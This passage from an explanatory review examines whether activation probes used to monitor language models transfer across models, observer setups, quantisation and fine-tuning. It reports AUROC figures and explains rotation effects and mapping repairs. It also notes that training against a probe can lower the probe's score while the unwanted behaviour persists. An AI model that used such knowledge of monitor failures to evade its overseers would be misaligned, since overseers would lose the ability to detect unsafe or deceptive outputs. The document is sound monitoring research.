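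Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B) on that model's own answers. Each probe then scored the other four models' answers by running the text through the model it was built on. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model value.

Probes on larger models did better on answers from every model, although they also had more adapter parameters. All the probes did worse on answers from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model may state facts that a smaller detector model hasn't learned and so can't identify as true.

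The test used only LoRA probes, so it doesn't show that plain linear probes transfer as well. In the earlier replay test on Qwen2.5-32B, a linear mean probe did much worse on a smaller model's responses.

### One observer for six generators

A developer can also plan from the start to run the probe on a separate model, which Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) call the observer in *Grounding Probes*. The observer processes the source material, the question and the finished response in one forward pass and generates no text. A linear probe uses the mean activation from a middle layer over the response to estimate whether the response contains anything the source doesn't support. Because the observer needs only text, the method also works on responses from models available only through an API.

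Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes for four observer models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth. They tested the probes on 2,700 other responses, 450 from each of six generators, and the AUROCs were between 0.879 and 0.894. Asking the same observers whether a response was unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, but the probes had the advantage of thousands of labelled examples, while the observers had a single untuned prompt. LettuceDetect, a 396-million-parameter text classifier trained on RAGTruth's labels, is a fairer baseline. Its AUROC was 0.864, and averaging its score with the best probe's gave an AUROC of 0.924.

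RAGTruth scores can reflect which model wrote the response, just as they can reflect the type of task. Hallucinations appeared in 9.3% of GPT-4's responses and 55.8% of Mistral-7B's. The best probe's mean AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.857 when measured within single generators, ranging from 0.811 for GPT-4 to 0.916 for Llama-2-13B. The probes therefore benefited somewhat from these differences in hallucination rates, but they still detected unsupported text within every generator and every task.

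All six generators also appeared in the training data. To measure how much this helped, Rathmayr and colleagues retrained the probes without one generator at a time. The retrained probes had still seen other generators' answers to the test questions, so in another version they removed those too. The mean change was −0.003, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.013. Leaving a generator out of training probably lowers performance by no more than about 0.02. But all six generators date from 2023, so the experiment can't show whether current models' errors are harder to detect.

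Changing the dataset made far more difference. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four observers, including on HaluEval without further training.

| Type of response | RAGTruth | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Summaries | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | not included | 0.682–0.804 |
| Structured data turned into prose | 0.861–0.880 | not included |

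The lack of dialogue in the training data may explain the weak results on dialogue, but RAGTruth does contain summaries, so the same explanation doesn't apply to summarization. A probe's performance can thus depend little on which model generated the text and still depend heavily on the dataset.

### What a second model can and cannot detect

An observer has no access to the generator's computation, so its probe can detect only what the observer can infer from the text using its own knowledge. In principle, this is enough for Grounding Probes, because whether a response is supported depends on source material that the observer can read.

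Invented entities are a harder case, since the generator's activations might show whether it was recalling a name or making one up. The small drop in performance in the five-model test suggests that Obeso and colleagues' probes depend little on information found only in the generator's activations. The probes may respond to features of the text, such as suspiciously specific details, or the models may lack information about many of the same things, such as particular court cases, because they were trained on similar data. A test on facts that only one of the two models can recall would help separate these explanations, but the study did not include one.

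Private information matters most for detecting lies that leave no sign in the text, because an observer can't detect those any better than any other reader can. Using a second model's token probabilities, as *Proxy Confidence* does, has the same limit.

The observer's forward pass also removes most of the saving in computation. Processing 1,000 tokens with a 14-billion-parameter observer takes 2.8 × 10^13 operations, a fifth of what Llama-3.3-70B needs for the same tokens. A 3-billion-parameter observer needs about 4%. On an A100, the observers took between 60 and 198 milliseconds per response, and LettuceDetect took 81.

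### Why weights don't fit another model

Applying the probe's weights directly to the generator's activations would avoid the extra pass, but it may not work because two models can represent the same information differently.

Suppose model A's activations encode intent and topic, as in the earlier toy example, but with intent as the first coordinate (1 or −1) and topic as the second (3 or −3). A probe with weights (1, 0) scores every request correctly. Model B encodes the same two things, but rotated by 90°, so (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B.

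| Request | Activation in A | Score | Activation in B | Score with A's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, chemistry | (1, 3) | 1 | (−3, 1) | −3 |
| Harmless, chemistry | (−1, 3) | −1 | (−3, −1) | −3 |
| Harmful, cooking | (1, −3) | 1 | (3, 1) | 3 |
| Harmless, cooking | (−1, −3) | −1 | (3, −1) | 3 |

On model B, the probe separates cooking from chemistry, and its AUROC for harm is 0.5. Model B still works well because its later layers learned to use the rotated space. Training doesn't force separately trained models to use the same axes. Their activations may also have different lengths, such as 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If they do, the probe's weights can't be applied at all.

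### Mapping one model onto another

If the operator knows the rotation, the remedy is simple. The weights (0, 1) classify every request in model B correctly. For real models, the operator has to estimate the relationship from texts that both models have read:

h_A ≈ M·h_B + c

The matrix M and the vector c come from linear regression and require no labels. Substituting this estimate into the probe's formula gives

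w·h_A ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·c

so the weights for model B are Mᵀw, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts, then moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between each pair of models in both directions. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe scores 0.97, a moved probe would score between 0.88 and 0.93.

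AUROC makes the loss look small because it has little room to vary near 1. Sadeghi and Becker also measured the distance between the two classes' mean scores in units of their spread, and the moved probes kept only 65% to 79% of that distance. The transfer also depended on some labels from the target, because they used the target's results to choose how strongly to regularise the probes.

They also moved a probe that predicts whether a model will fail to answer a factual question correctly, and it kept 89% to 96% of its above-chance AUROC. This is encouraging because such failures depend on the model and not just on the text. However, most of the failures were refusals to guess, and the models agreed moderately well on which questions they couldn't answer, so the probe may have detected obscure questions more than gaps particular to the target model's knowledge.

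Another approach replaces the coordinates with angles, which a rotation doesn't change. In the toy example, the two chemistry requests are 37° apart in both models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes each text by its angles to several hundred shared examples, called anchors, and trains the probe on those angles. The new model has to process the anchors once, but nobody has to label its responses.

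On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC, but the losses were uneven. For the results in the table, the researchers chose the source model by testing its probe on other labelled models.

| Task | Probe trained on the target | Probe moved from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
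| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |

The method also uses more computation than a linear probe because it compares activations from all layers with every anchor. For Llama-3.3-70B and 600 anchors, this takes about 7.9 × 10^8 operations per token, which is 48,000 times as many as a linear probe uses but only 0.6% of the model's own computation.

Other attempts have had mixed results. *Rift* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98 for deception probes transferred among three model families, but the probes partly detected prompt structure, and transfer was more fragile once the texts were matched for length. In *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), the correlation between truthfulness scores in Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B rose from 0.10 to 0.31 after a rotation aligned the two models, but remained below the correlation between models of the same family. Rathmayr and colleagues did not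 test transferring their probes between observers and expect transfer to fail without alignment.

### Compressing or fine-tuning the home model

An update keeps the model's layers and width, so the old probe's weights can at least be applied to the new version. Very small numerical changes do little harm. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) changed the batch size and numerical precision and found that fewer than one in a thousand verdicts on prompts changed. During generation, the rounding differences sometimes changed which token the model chose, and nearly all changes in the probe's verdict occurred when the text also changed. Rathmayr and colleagues found larger effects when they accidentally mixed precisions during development. AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16, though the accidental change may have been larger than ordinary rounding.

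*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained the probes at six layers for four targets and left them unchanged while updating the models. After quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, only 1.9% of the probes lost 0.05 or more in AUROC, and none fell below 0.70. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% lost at least 0.05 and 14% fell below 0.70. When the model was already quantised before fine-tuning, 54% lost at least 0.05.

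The damage depended strongly on what the probe was detecting. The next table combines all the updates.

| Target | Median AUROC before | Median change | Share losing at least 0.05 | Median change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes prompts | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
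| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

For high-stakes prompts, the median AUROC hardly changed, but the probe caught far fewer cases at a strict threshold. An operator who checks only the AUROC after an update could miss the drop in detection.

Duan evaluated 720 combinations of probe and LoRA update, but they came from only six fine-tuned models, which makes the percentages less precise than the number of tests suggests. Two of the three kinds of fine-tuning targeted safety or privacy, so they may have changed exactly what some of the probes measured.

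### Probes that survived a larger change

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probe performance barely dropped even after much heavier training. He trained probes on four base models, which had learned only to predict text. He then applied them unchanged to two models built from each base, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model. The AUROCs measure how well the probes detected unsafe prompts in XSTest, and the angles measure how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated.

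| Base model | Base | Reasoning model | Chat model | Rotation, reasoning / chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 35° / 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 35° / 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 31° / 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 31° / 17° |

The toy example shows that the damage from a rotation of about 30° depends on how much the activations vary along the direction that the rotation mixes into the score, here topic. After a 30° rotation, the old probe's score is 0.87 times intent minus 0.5 times topic. With topic values of 3 and −3, a harmful chemistry request scores −0.63, a harmless cooking request scores 0.63, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75. If topic varies only between 0.5 and −0.5, every harmful request still scores above every harmless one.

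Duan's and Tsatsos's results agree on XSTest, which both used. The XSTest probes were by far Duan's most stable. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan's averages include six fixed layers. But it's unclear how probes for other targets would perform. Tsatsos found similarly small changes in AUROC on a second set of harmful and harmless prompts, whereas more than a third of Duan's probes for harmful prompts lost at least 0.05.

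Tsatsos's thresholds were less stable than his rankings. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

Fine-tuning is riskier if the developer uses the probe's score as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that an unchanged probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. Its experiments therefore include probes that the developer keeps updating during training.

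### Repairing or retraining an outdated probe

Fine-tuning seems to move the information more often than it destroys it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. He also used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the updated model's activations back to the old model's. The map repaired all 111 damaged probes he tested, but the standard was lenient. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or reached 0.70. The results for personal information are stronger evidence, because those probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and the map restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861, about their original level.

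The repair works only if the operator can still run the old model or has stored its activations. It also leaves open what happens when a developer replaces the model with one trained from scratch. None of these studies followed a deployed monitor such as Anthropic's or Google's from one generation of a commercial model to the next.

Retraining a probe for a new model may be fairly easy when the label depends only on the text. A harmful prompt is harmful whichever model reads it, so the developer can run the new model on the old labelled prompts and fit a new probe without relabelling them. Similarly, Obeso and colleagues found that a hallucination probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own, with AUROCs within 0.02 of each other.

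If a probe predicts the model's own success, labels from the old model can't be reused, because the new model solves different problems. Transferring the probe's weights would save the most work in this case, since the alternative is to generate and check new answers or agent runs. There is little evidence that such transfer works. In Sadeghi and Becker's test on factual questions, the probe mostly predicted refusals to guess, and none of these studies transferred a probe that predicts whether an agent's run will fail.
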